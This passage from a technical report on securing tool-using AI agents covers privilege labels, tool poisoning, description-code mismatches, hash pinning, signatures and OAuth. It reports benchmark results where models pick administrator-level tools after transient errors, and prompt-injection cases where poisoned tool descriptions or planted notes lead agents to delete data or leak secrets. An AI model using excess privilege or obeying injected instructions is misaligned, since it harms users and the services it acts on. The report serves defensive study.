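A client that ignores labels could still pass them to the model, which might then choose its tools more carefully. Suppose the shop also offers an administrator's tool, `adjust_balance`, which can credit any amount to any customer. Either tool could return Dana's 40 dollars, but `issue_refund` needs much less authority. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should use no more authority than its task requires, so `issue_refund` is the better choice.

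*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether models follow this principle. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the model a task, three standard tools and three riskier ones. The riskier tools might use administrator rights, bypass a safety check, affect more people, expose more data or make a lasting change where a temporary one would do. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so a model never needs a riskier one.

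The tools are simulated, and the standard ones return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, when the model first tries them. The model has five turns and can retry the same tool, try another standard tool or use a riskier one. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the model uses a riskier tool before trying all three standard ones.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Failures made riskier choices much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a riskier tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two. At the shop, a brief outage at the payment service could similarly lead the model to switch from `issue_refund` to `adjust_balance`.

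Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested two small models that became far better at refusing after such training, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other. This makes sense, because Dana's request is harmless and the model has permission to use both tools. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's over-privileged choices to 27.0 per cent. But most developers who connect an agent to a service cannot retrain its model, so a label would be a much easier remedy if it worked.

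### Showing the model each tool's privilege

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested that remedy on all 544 scenarios with eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They gave each tool a class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In one scenario, an agent must change an employee's manager. The standard tool makes the change through the personnel system and has the label "write, cost 3/10". Another tool writes directly to the database and has the label "administer, cost 8/10".

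A language model drafted the labels without being shown which tools were marked as risky in the benchmark. An independent rater then scored a sample of 150 tools, matching the labels on class for 82 per cent and coming within two points on cost for 88 per cent.

Each model worked under five conditions:

- **No signal:** the model received the benchmark's ordinary prompt and tool descriptions.
- **Labels:** each description ended with the tool's class and cost, and one extra sentence in the prompt explained them.
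- **Instruction:** the prompt told the model to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry or try other tools at the same privilege level first.
- **Both:** the model received the labels and the instruction.
- **Neutral control:** each description ended with a typical response time, in the same format as the labels.

The neutral control tests whether any extra note would have the same effect. In every condition the first call to each standard tool failed and a second call succeeded, while the riskier tools always worked. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model used a riskier tool before trying all the standard ones:

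| Model | No signal | Neutral control | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 64.7 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 30.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 42.5 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
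| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Labels reduced these choices on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost no room to improve. The largest drop was on Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate fell by 19.3 percentage points, or about half. The response times produced no significant reduction on any model and significant increases on two, so the labels worked because of the information they gave about privilege. The labels worked about as well as the instruction on DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2, but the instruction worked considerably better on the three Qwen models.

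### Delay without avoidance

The benchmark's measure makes the labels look more effective than they were. It stops counting a riskier tool once the model has tried all three standard tools, even though any of them would have worked on a second call. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also recorded how often a model completed the task without using a riskier tool at all:

| Model | No signal | Labels | Instruction | Both |
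|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

By this measure, labels alone made little difference, except on Kimi K2.5. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use of riskier tools fell by 19.3 points, but later use rose by 15.1 points. For example, in a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B with no signal tried one standard tool, received an error and switched to a riskier tool. With labels alone, it tried all three standard tools and then used the same riskier one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

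The labels marked the less powerful tools, but only the instruction directed the model to retry them. Together they raised safe completion on seven of the eight models, with the largest gain on Qwen3.5-397B, from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. That model still used a riskier tool in 39.3 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more scenarios safely with the instruction alone than with both.

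Some low figures also need careful interpretation. Claude often tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped, sometimes explaining that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This counts as an incomplete task in the experiment, but Dana might well prefer it to an unnecessary use of administrator rights. Llama appeared to improve with labels, but its overall completion rate fell from 82.0 to 45.2 per cent, largely because it called tools that did not exist.

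The experiment is also limited because it ran each condition once, used simulated tools, and tested eight models, none of which is among the best available in late 2026. More capable models may need labels less, as the results for Claude and GPT-5.2 suggest, or may use them better.

### Wrong labels and vague ones

In the main experiment, the costs perfectly separated standard tools from riskier ones, which real labels would not always do. Parkinson and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 100 scenarios, replacing 30 per cent of the costs with random numbers. Most of the benefit remained, with over-privileged choices falling from 53 to 38 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 55 to 44 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With correct costs, the rates were 40 and 39 per cent. The margins of error were about 9 points either way, so the test cannot show whether accurate costs were better than partly wrong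 ones.

This is reassuring about honest mistakes but not about deception, because the random costs were not designed to mislead and the read, write and administer classes remained correct. A hostile developer would put a low cost on the most dangerous tool. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that uses labels could then follow a false one, and they conclude that labels must come from a source that the model's input cannot change.

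The same test compared different forms of label. Grading cost as low, medium or high worked on both models. The class alone helped Qwen3-8B but made no difference to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and free-text notes had little or no clear effect. MCP's true-or-false hints are closer to a bare class than to a graded cost. `issue_refund` and `adjust_balance` both change data in ways that may be irreversible, so they could carry identical values for `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. To steer the model towards the less powerful tool, the shop would have to state the difference in the descriptions, for example by marking `adjust_balance` as high privilege, and add an instruction to retry `issue_refund` after a temporary error.

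### Security warnings in tool descriptions

A description can also warn the model about attacks. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on tools that pass unchecked input to a sensitive operation. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, might accept an address inside the company's private network. The descriptions named the sensitive operation, the arguments that might carry hostile input, the likely type of attack and the requests the model should refuse. Security restrictions appeared in the descriptions of only 7 per cent of the 1,856 published tools in the study.

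With GPT-4o and 792 attack prompts, the warnings reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.6 to 6.7 per cent. A general warning about this class of vulnerability reduced it to 21.6 per cent, and a specific warning about the wrong vulnerability reduced it to 9.9 per cent. Since a wrong warning worked nearly as well as a correct one, much of the benefit probably came from making the model more cautious in general. Asking the model to reconsider each call reduced the share to 2.2 per cent without any warning and to 0.04 per cent with the correct one.

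These are large reductions, but GPT-4o is an old model. Both of the study's measures count only successful attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate requests a more suspicious model would refuse. That would matter to Dana if the agent began to treat ordinary refunds as fraud. The faulty code also stays in place, so the tool remains vulnerable to any call the model fails to stop.

### Why a label is no barrier

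A label helps a model that is trying to do what its user wants but cannot tell which of two tools is more powerful or which call is suspicious. However, a model can understand a label and still make the call, because it may be following an injected instruction to take the destructive action that the label describes.

Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server for notes, using five low-cost models and four development kits in their default settings. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. In one version of the server, the delete tool's only protection was its annotation. One model never attempted the planted deletion. The other four attempted it 180 times in 320 runs, and every attempt succeeded because neither the client nor the server checked whether the user had asked for that deletion.

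## Checking that a tool definition is true and has not been changed

The shop has good reason to believe the definition of `issue_refund`, which comes from its own developer, but less reason to believe a definition from another company's server. Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not check that a definition matches the code behind it, and none of the fields it lists for a tool holds a signature. That leaves the checking to the client and the people who configure it.

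### Four ways a definition can mislead

Suppose the shop connects its agent to a parcel-tracking company's server as well as its own. The new definitions could mislead the model, or the shop, in four ways:

| Failure | Example | Assumption that fails | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | The description of `track_parcel` contains an instruction to put customer details into other calls | The text only documents the tool | Reading the whole definition before the model receives it |
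| Description-code mismatch | A tool described as looking up a parcel also changes its delivery address | The description matches the code | Comparing the description with the code or the tool's behaviour |
| Rug pull | The company rewrites an approved description a month later | The definition in use is the one the shop approved | A stored hash, with a review of every change |
| Squatting | The server offers its own tool called `issue_refund` | The name shows whose tool it is | Names tied to a known server, or a signature |

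Tool poisoning, a term from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), is prompt injection placed in a tool definition. A poisoned tool can affect the model without being called because, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains, its description reaches the model before any call. For example, text in a parcel-tracking tool's description can change how the model uses `issue_refund`.

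A poisoned tool may do exactly what its description says, so comparing the description with the code may reveal nothing wrong. Mismatches between the two are often accidental, because developers change code and forget to update the description. The failures can also combine, as when an attacker uses a rug pull to add poisoned text after the shop has finished its review.

### How often models follow hidden instructions

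*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added poisoned definitions to the tool lists of 45 real servers and tested 20 model configurations on 1,348 cases. The poisoned text was meant to make the model misuse a legitimate tool, for example by changing the recipient of an email. On average, 36.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 per cent. Every model refused less than 3 per cent of the time. The study judged success by the call the model proposed and did not check whether that call would have done any harm.

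In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) also ran the calls. In July 2026 they tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios, using 11 agent frameworks and one set-up without a framework. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a usable result, and the attack succeeded in 22.9 per cent of those.

Rates for individual models varied widely around that average. Attacks succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5, 12.4 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 49.7 per cent against Amazon Nova Pro. The rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7 per cent, about twice that of Mistral Large 2, so newer models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 10 times, but in 4 of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

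Shaikh and Montaruli planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to act as the attacker. In 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the server received the secret, and in another 487 it received a request without the secret. The other 1,371 were counted as successful based on the agent's calls alone, mostly because the calls went to dummy tools that recorded them and sent nothing. Actual theft was therefore confirmed in far fewer cases than the headline rate suggests. The attacks also followed published techniques, so some models may have resisted them because their training data included similar text.

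The framework made much less difference than the model. No framework inspected descriptions for hidden instructions, and nine of the twelve set-ups had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent.

Deliberate poisoning seems to be rare in public registries, the catalogues where developers list their servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) covers four registries and about 31,000 tool entries. It reports suspicious tool metadata on only 18 servers, and in five cases the developers had apparently mentioned another tool without realising that this could confuse a model.

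### How often descriptions and code disagree

Mismatches are far more common. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They found that the description did not match the code in 1,907 tools (9.93 per cent), and that 35 per cent of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3 per cent of the tools had no description.

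The program DCIChecker collects a tool's code, along with the functions it calls, and gives this code and the tool's description to a language model. It asks the model once whether the two are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of the question affects the answer. If the answers conflict, the program uses a third query to decide.

The researchers checked 400 results by hand, half of them flagged by the program and half passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. The misses affect the overall estimate more than the false alarms do, because the program passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If the same error rates hold throughout, about 13 per cent of the tools with usable descriptions have a mismatch, compared with the 11.2 per cent that the program found.

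The most common mismatch, at 35.4 per cent of cases, was a description of features that the code did not have. This can waste a call or remove a safeguard. One trading tool was described as requiring the user to confirm each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. If `issue_refund` were falsely described in the same way, the shop might decide that its client didn't need to ask Dana. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. One tool, described as converting local PDF files, uploaded them to an outside service.

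*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches between code and documentation in 13.6 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with the 35 per cent above, because the study compared the code with each project's README and manifest files, which the model may never see, and scored the overlap for the whole server. It also ignored features that the documentation promised but the code lacked. Some of the omissions it found were serious. For example, one financial server's documentation left out its functions for placing and cancelling orders.

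### Approving servers and telling their tools apart

The shop's first defence is to decide which servers its agent may use. Microsoft advises companies to keep a list of approved publishers and servers, name an owner for each outside server, and enable only the tools that an agent needs. In *SMCP*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose building this into the protocol through a trusted registry that admits only verified and traceable participants. Such a registry makes it harder for a stranger to pose as the parcel company, but it does not establish that the company's tool descriptions are accurate unless it also reviews them.

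The client then has to keep the approved servers' tools apart, since the parcel server may legitimately offer an `issue_refund` too. The shop should choose a prefix for each server, as in `shop.issue_refund` and `parcels.issue_refund`, and tie each prefix to a server address in its configuration. MCP warns against relying on the name a server reports for itself, because another server may report the same name.

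Prefixes stop the client from accidentally sending a call to the wrong server, but the model can still choose the wrong tool. In *MCPXKIT* (2025), attacks using tool descriptions that interfered with other tools, or advertised their own tool as the best option, succeeded in more than 70 per cent of trials. Each attack had only ten trials, so the figure is rough.

A stricter client can refuse to load two tools with the same name. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks Shaikh and Montaruli tested, does this, which blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server reused a legitimate name. Its overall attack rate was 16.6 per cent, well below that of most other frameworks. Its developers had not designed the rule as a defence against poisoning.

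Copying may be uncommon among ordinary published tools. In the random sample of registry servers described earlier, Afsar found no near-duplicate descriptions by different authors. But a squatter has most to gain by imitating a few well-known tools, and a random sample could easily miss those copies.

### Keeping a hash of the approved definition

A server's tool definitions can change after the server has been approved. Microsoft describes a scenario in which a finance team approves an outside server that checks invoices. A developer later changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. The new description contains an instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to the agent's next request. The client does not prompt for a new approval, and the analyst who triggers the request sees only a normal answer.

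Comparing hashes would have exposed the change. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and even a small edit to the data produces a different one. When the shop approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its definition, then compares it with a new hash each time it fetches the definition again. If the two differ, the client withholds the new version until someone reviews it. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* calls this tool pinning and describes a scanner that offers it.

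Several details determine whether pinning works:

- The hash should cover the whole definition, including the schemas and annotations, because an attacker can put instructions in the description of a single argument.
- The client should first convert the definition to a standard form, so that a harmless change in the order of the fields doesn't raise an alarm.
- Each tool needs its own hash. A server may show different tools to callers with different permissions, so a hash of the full list would change from one employee to another.
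- The client should keep the approved text as well as its hash, since a reviewer needs to see what changed.
- The client should not wait for the server to announce a change. MCP only recommends such announcements, and a dishonest server can simply omit them.

None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares new definitions with old ones. The researchers sent five reports of these and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation", and Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. A business that uses one of these frameworks will probably have to add pinning itself.

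Pinning also preserves a definition that was already poisoned when it was approved, so the review before the first approval matters most. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that looks for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The missed attacks included instructions phrased as company policy, written in another language or delivered in a tool's results.

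Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that properly referred the model to another tool. The description of `issue_refund` would probably trigger a false alarm too, because it includes "Call get_order first". Such guidance helps a model choose correctly, so the shop should treat an alarm as a reason to read the definition. It should also read the definitions that pass.

### Signatures and ETDI

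A hash can show that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. To show who a definition came from, the developer needs to add a digital signature. The developer signs the definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. It doesn't prove that the text is true, because a dishonest developer can sign a false description.

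Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures to MCP. ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, and it works as follows:

1. The developer creates a key pair and publishes the public key, for example through a trusted registry.
2. The developer writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, such as the OAuth scope `refunds:write`, and signs all of it.
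3. The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.
4. The client looks for an earlier approval. If the tool or the version is new, it asks the user to approve the definition and its permissions. If the version number is the same but the hash is different, it reports tampering and asks again.
5. The client stores the approved version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

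In a second form of ETDI, an authorisation server issues a signed token that names the tool, its version and its scopes. This token identifies the tool, unlike Dana's access token, which lets the client act for her. The client accepts the tool's token only from an issuer it trusts. If the developer later widens the tool's scopes, the old token no longer matches and the user has to approve the tool again. The issuer can also withdraw a developer's credentials after a break-in.

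Bhatt and colleagues link to demonstration code but report no measurements, such as how many attacks ETDI stops, how much delay it adds or whether users read the approval requests. They use "tool poisoning" for their main target, a tool that impersonates a trusted one, which this report calls squatting. Signatures are well suited to preventing impersonation but offer little protection against hidden instructions from a developer the client already trusts.

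ETDI's protection against rug pulls is also incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a wallpaper tool changes the server's code to upload financial documents but keeps the same version number. If the owner doesn't change the signed definition, the hash and signature still match. ETDI lets a developer include a hash of the interface specification for the service behind the tool, but the code can change without affecting that specification. The approved permissions help only if some other software enforces them.

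### Signed Agent Cards in A2A

Signatures of this kind already exist in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to work with one another. Each A2A agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its address, abilities and sign-in requirements. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, someone who substitutes a false card could send calls to a different host or remove a sign-in requirement. A signature lets the client detect the substitution.

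The Agentic AI Foundation describes how software checks a card's signature. The software first puts the card into a standard form, so that equivalent copies produce identical bytes. It then verifies the signature with a key that it fetches from an address supplied with the signature. An impostor could supply their own address and key, so the client needs a list of signers it accepts, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* also notes.

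A2A 1.0 makes signing agent cards optional and recommends that clients verify any signature they find. A client that also accepts unsigned cards gains little protection, because an attacker can replace the card's text and remove the signature. A card describes an agent as a whole, so its signature doesn't cover the tool definitions on any MCP server that the agent uses.

### Comparing the definition with the tool's behaviour

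To find out whether a definition is true, someone has to compare it with what the tool does. A program such as DCIChecker can do an initial check if the source code is available. Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute because they look for different faults. Shi and colleagues confirmed 197 mismatches by hand. The scanner Agent Scan flagged 50 of them, the code analyser Semgrep flagged 5, and DCIChecker found 192. The comparison favours DCIChecker because the researchers drew nearly all of these cases from tools that it had already flagged.

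The parcel company may not share its code, and even if it did, the shop could not be sure that the server was running that code. The shop can still test the tool from outside by creating a test order with a unique marker in the customer's address, calling `track_parcel`, and checking whether the order has changed or the marker has turned up anywhere unexpected. A failed test is strong evidence against the description, but a passed test is weaker evidence for it, since a tool can behave differently for a real customer. Microsoft recommends alerts during normal use for new network addresses, additional parameters and unusual patterns of queries.

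### A new field overnight

Suppose the shop pins and signs its own definitions too. Later, the client fetches `issue_refund`, and the definition has a new optional argument, `order_history`. According to its description, the model should include the customer's recent orders for fraud screening.

The hash no longer matches, so the client keeps using the approved version and alerts a reviewer. Dana can still refund 40 dollars on order 1042 because the new argument is optional. If the server had made the argument required, her calls would fail until the review was complete, which is a drawback of pinning.

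The client then checks the signature. If it is invalid, someone may have altered the definition without access to the signing key, or the developer may have forgotten to sign the release. Either way, the client should reject the definition. If the signature is valid, someone with access to the key signed the new field, but that person could be the developer or an intruder in the shop's release system.

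The reviewer has to ask why a refund needs the customer's order history and where the server sends it. The shop's own server already has the orders, so there is little reason for the model to supply them. The code might show that the field feeds a genuine fraud check, or that it goes to a company with no part in the refund. The three checks give different results depending on what happened overnight:

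| What happened | Hash | Signature | Review of the text and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer added a genuine fraud check | Changed | Valid | Finds a real use and can approve it or ask for a simpler design |
| An intruder edited the definition without the key | Changed | Invalid | Unnecessary for blocking the tool, but useful for investigating the intrusion |
| An intruder used the release system to sign the edit | Changed | Valid | Finds that the refund doesn't need the data |
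| Someone changed only the code, which now sends order details to another company | Unchanged | Valid | Finds the change only if someone examines the new code or tests the tool |

In the last case, both the hash and signature checks pass, so nothing prompts a review. The shop therefore needs to review and test its own code at every release. It cannot see when the parcel company releases changes to its server, so it has to repeat the tests of that server on a schedule.

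## Connecting the agent's client to a service with OAuth

Before Dana's client can use `issue_refund`, it needs an access token that the shop's tool server will accept. It gets one through OAuth's authorisation code flow. Dana signs in to the authorisation server in her browser and approves the connection. The authorisation server sends a short-lived code back through the browser, and the client exchanges that code for the access token.

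An attacker can interfere with this exchange by supplying a false address, stealing a code or sending a response from a different sign-in. The defence is to bind parts of the exchange together in pairs, such as a code and the client that asked for it.

Suppose Dana's agent is a desktop application from an outside vendor. In OAuth's terms, it is a public client, one that cannot reliably keep a secret because it runs on a machine its developer doesn't control. The sample messages below follow the July 2026 revision of MCP, with some fields omitted and URLs left unencoded for readability.

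### Finding the right authorisation server

The client first sends an ordinary MCP request without a token, and the tool server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://tools.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="refunds:write"
```

The header gives the scope the client should request and the address of a document about the tool server. If the header omits that address, the client tries two standard locations on the same host, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) explains. The document names the authorisation server:

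```json
{
  "resource": "https://tools.shop.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.shop.example"]
}
```

The client then fetches the authorisation server's own metadata:

```json
{
  "issuer": "https://login.shop.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.shop.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.shop.example/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
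  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
}
```

The `issuer` is the authorisation server's identifier. The client must discard the metadata if this value differs from the identifier it used to find this document. Without this check, an attacker could publish a document that combines the shop's issuer with the attacker's own token endpoint. The client would later receive a response from the issuer it expected and send Dana's code to the attacker.

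The client also needs to treat every address in these documents as untrusted, because a hostile tool server could have supplied it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how such a server could direct a client to a machine inside a company's private network. Clients should therefore require HTTPS and block private addresses. They must not open the sign-in page through a command shell, which might run part of the address as a command.

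### Binding the client to a callback address

The authorisation server next needs a client ID, which identifies the program requesting access, and a callback address, which is where it sends the browser with the code after Dana approves. OAuth calls the callback address a redirect URI. Registration links the client ID to the callback address, and the authorisation server must check that the callback address in each request exactly matches a registered one.

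Without this binding, an attacker could send Dana a sign-in link that contains the vendor's client ID and the attacker's callback address. Dana would sign in on the shop's genuine page, and her browser would deliver the code to the attacker.

A client with no earlier relationship to the shop can register through a Client ID Metadata Document. The vendor publishes a short file on its website, and the file's address becomes the client ID:

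```json
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorisation server fetches the file, checks that its `client_id` matches the file's address, and accepts only the callback addresses listed in the file. The address 127.0.0.1 always means the computer running the browser, so the code goes to a program on Dana's machine.

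Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) allows two other methods. In pre-registration, someone sets up the client ID in advance. In dynamic registration, the client sends its name and callback addresses to the authorisation server, which issues an ID automatically. The three methods compare as follows:

| | Pre-registration | Dynamic registration | Client ID Metadata Document |
|---|---|---|---|
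| Evidence of who the client is | The person who registered it | None, unless the server asks for some | Control of the web address |
| If the authorisation server changes | Someone must register the client again | The client must register again | The same ID still works |
| Main drawback | Manual work for each client and server | Strangers can register misleading names and callback addresses | Another program on the user's computer can pose as the client |
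| Position in July 2026 | First choice where an ID exists | Deprecated, kept for older servers | Recommended where the parties have no earlier relationship |

If the shop supports only one agent, pre-registration is simple and lets the shop control which vendor it admits. It is impractical for a public tool server because neither side can know in advance which clients will connect. Dynamic registration solved that problem but allowed any client to register. It also caused ordinary failures, such as when an authorisation server assumed that a desktop client was a web application and rejected its local callback address. Clients that still use dynamic registration must now declare their application type.

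A client ID obtained through pre-registration or dynamic registration is valid only with the authorisation server that issued it. If the shop's tool server later listed a different authorisation server, the client could not reuse the old ID there.

Client ID Metadata Documents have drawbacks too. The authorisation server has to fetch an address supplied by a stranger, so it needs the same protection against private addresses as the client. The documents also cannot stop a malicious program on Dana's computer from impersonating the client, because the program could use the vendor's public client ID and wait for the code at the local callback address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends an additional warning when a client lists only local callback addresses, and allows the authorisation server to demand further proof that the client is genuine.

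### Asking Dana for consent

The client now opens Dana's browser at this address, shown here on several lines:

```text
https://login.shop.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=refunds:write
  &resource=https://tools.shop.example/mcp
  &state=k7Qz41xV
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
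  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

After Dana signs in, the authorisation server displays a consent page. The page should make clear that Example Agent is asking to issue refunds on her behalf and that the authorisation code will go to a program on her computer. When a client uses a Client ID Metadata Document, MCP requires the page to show the host name of the callback address, so that Dana approves a specific destination. If the page names only the agent, she can't tell when the code will go to an unfamiliar website.

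The host name is much less helpful against an impostor on her own computer, because the genuine client and the impostor both use 127.0.0.1.

If a tool server runs its own consent page before sending the user on to another service, the Model Context Protocol requires the server to record approval separately for each client, so that Dana's approval of one agent doesn't cover another. The server must also prevent other websites from embedding the page, since an attacker could disguise the approval button as something else.

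### Checking where the response came from

When Dana approves, the authorisation server sends her browser to the callback address:

```text
http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=c8Xw2RtP
  &state=k7Qz41xV
  &iss=https://login.shop.example
```

The client sends a random `state` value with its request and checks that the response contains the same value, which confirms that the response belongs to that request. Without this check, an attacker could start a sign-in with their own account and trick Dana's browser into delivering the resulting code to her client. The agent would then work in the attacker's account, where the attacker could read whatever Dana entered. MCP recommends `state` for ordinary clients but does not require it.

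The `iss` value identifies which server issued the response. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which a client sends one authorisation server's code to another. Suppose Dana's client also connects to the parcel company, and an attacker controls that company's authorisation server. When Dana tries to sign in to the parcel company, the attacker's server forwards her browser to the shop's authorisation server. She sees a genuine shop page and approves. Her client is still waiting for the parcel company's response, so it sends the shop's code to the attacker.

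To prevent this, the client records the expected issuer before it opens the browser. In the attack, it would have recorded the parcel company's issuer but received the shop's, so it would reject the response. The two values must match exactly, so even an added slash counts as a difference. According to Model Context Protocol, the attack is more common in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically connects to many servers.

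The protection is still incomplete because authorisation servers are advised, but not required, to send `iss`. If the server's metadata indicates support for `iss`, the client must reject a response without it. Otherwise, the client may proceed. A future revision is expected to require servers to send it.

### Exchanging the code with PKCE

The client can now exchange the code for a token:

```http
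POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=c8Xw2RtP
&client_id=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https://tools.shop.example/mcp
```

The `code_verifier` belongs to PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which binds the code to the client that started the request. It works in three steps:

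1. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random verifier and keeps it.
2. It puts a hash of the verifier, called the challenge, in the authorisation request. The method S256 uses the SHA-256 hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse.
3. When the client exchanges the code, it reveals the verifier. The authorisation server hashes it and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge.

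Without PKCE, anyone who intercepted the code could exchange it, because a public client has no secret to prove its identity. An older PKCE method, `plain`, uses the verifier itself as the challenge, so it doesn't protect against someone who has seen the authorisation request. MCP requires clients to use S256 if they are technically capable of it. If the authorisation server's metadata doesn't list any PKCE methods, the client must stop.

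PKCE does not help if the attacker started the request. An attacker who registers a client and sends Dana a sign-in link also chooses the verifier behind the challenge in that link, so only the registration rules and the consent page can stop the attack.

### Calling the tool with the token

The authorisation server returns the access token, sometimes with a refresh token, which lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking Dana to sign in again. The client presents the access token in a header:

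```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund
```

The `resource` parameter in the two earlier requests identified, for the authorisation server, the tool server the client intended to use. An authorisation server that supports the parameter binds the token to that tool server as its audience. The tool server must reject any token not issued for it.

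This binding protects Dana from a malicious tool server. Suppose the parcel company's server names the shop's authorisation server as its own. Dana signs in to the shop, and her client sends the resulting token to the parcel company. If the token had no audience, the company could use it at the shop's tool server to issue refunds. But her client requested the token for the parcel server, so the shop's tool server rejects it.

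If a token has the right audience but lacks a scope that a later call needs, the client has to request that scope.

### How MCP's rules changed

MCP had none of these rules when it launched. Model Context Protocol (2024) left authentication and authorisation out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. The rules then changed in every later revision:

| Revision | Main changes |
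|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No standard method of authentication or authorisation |
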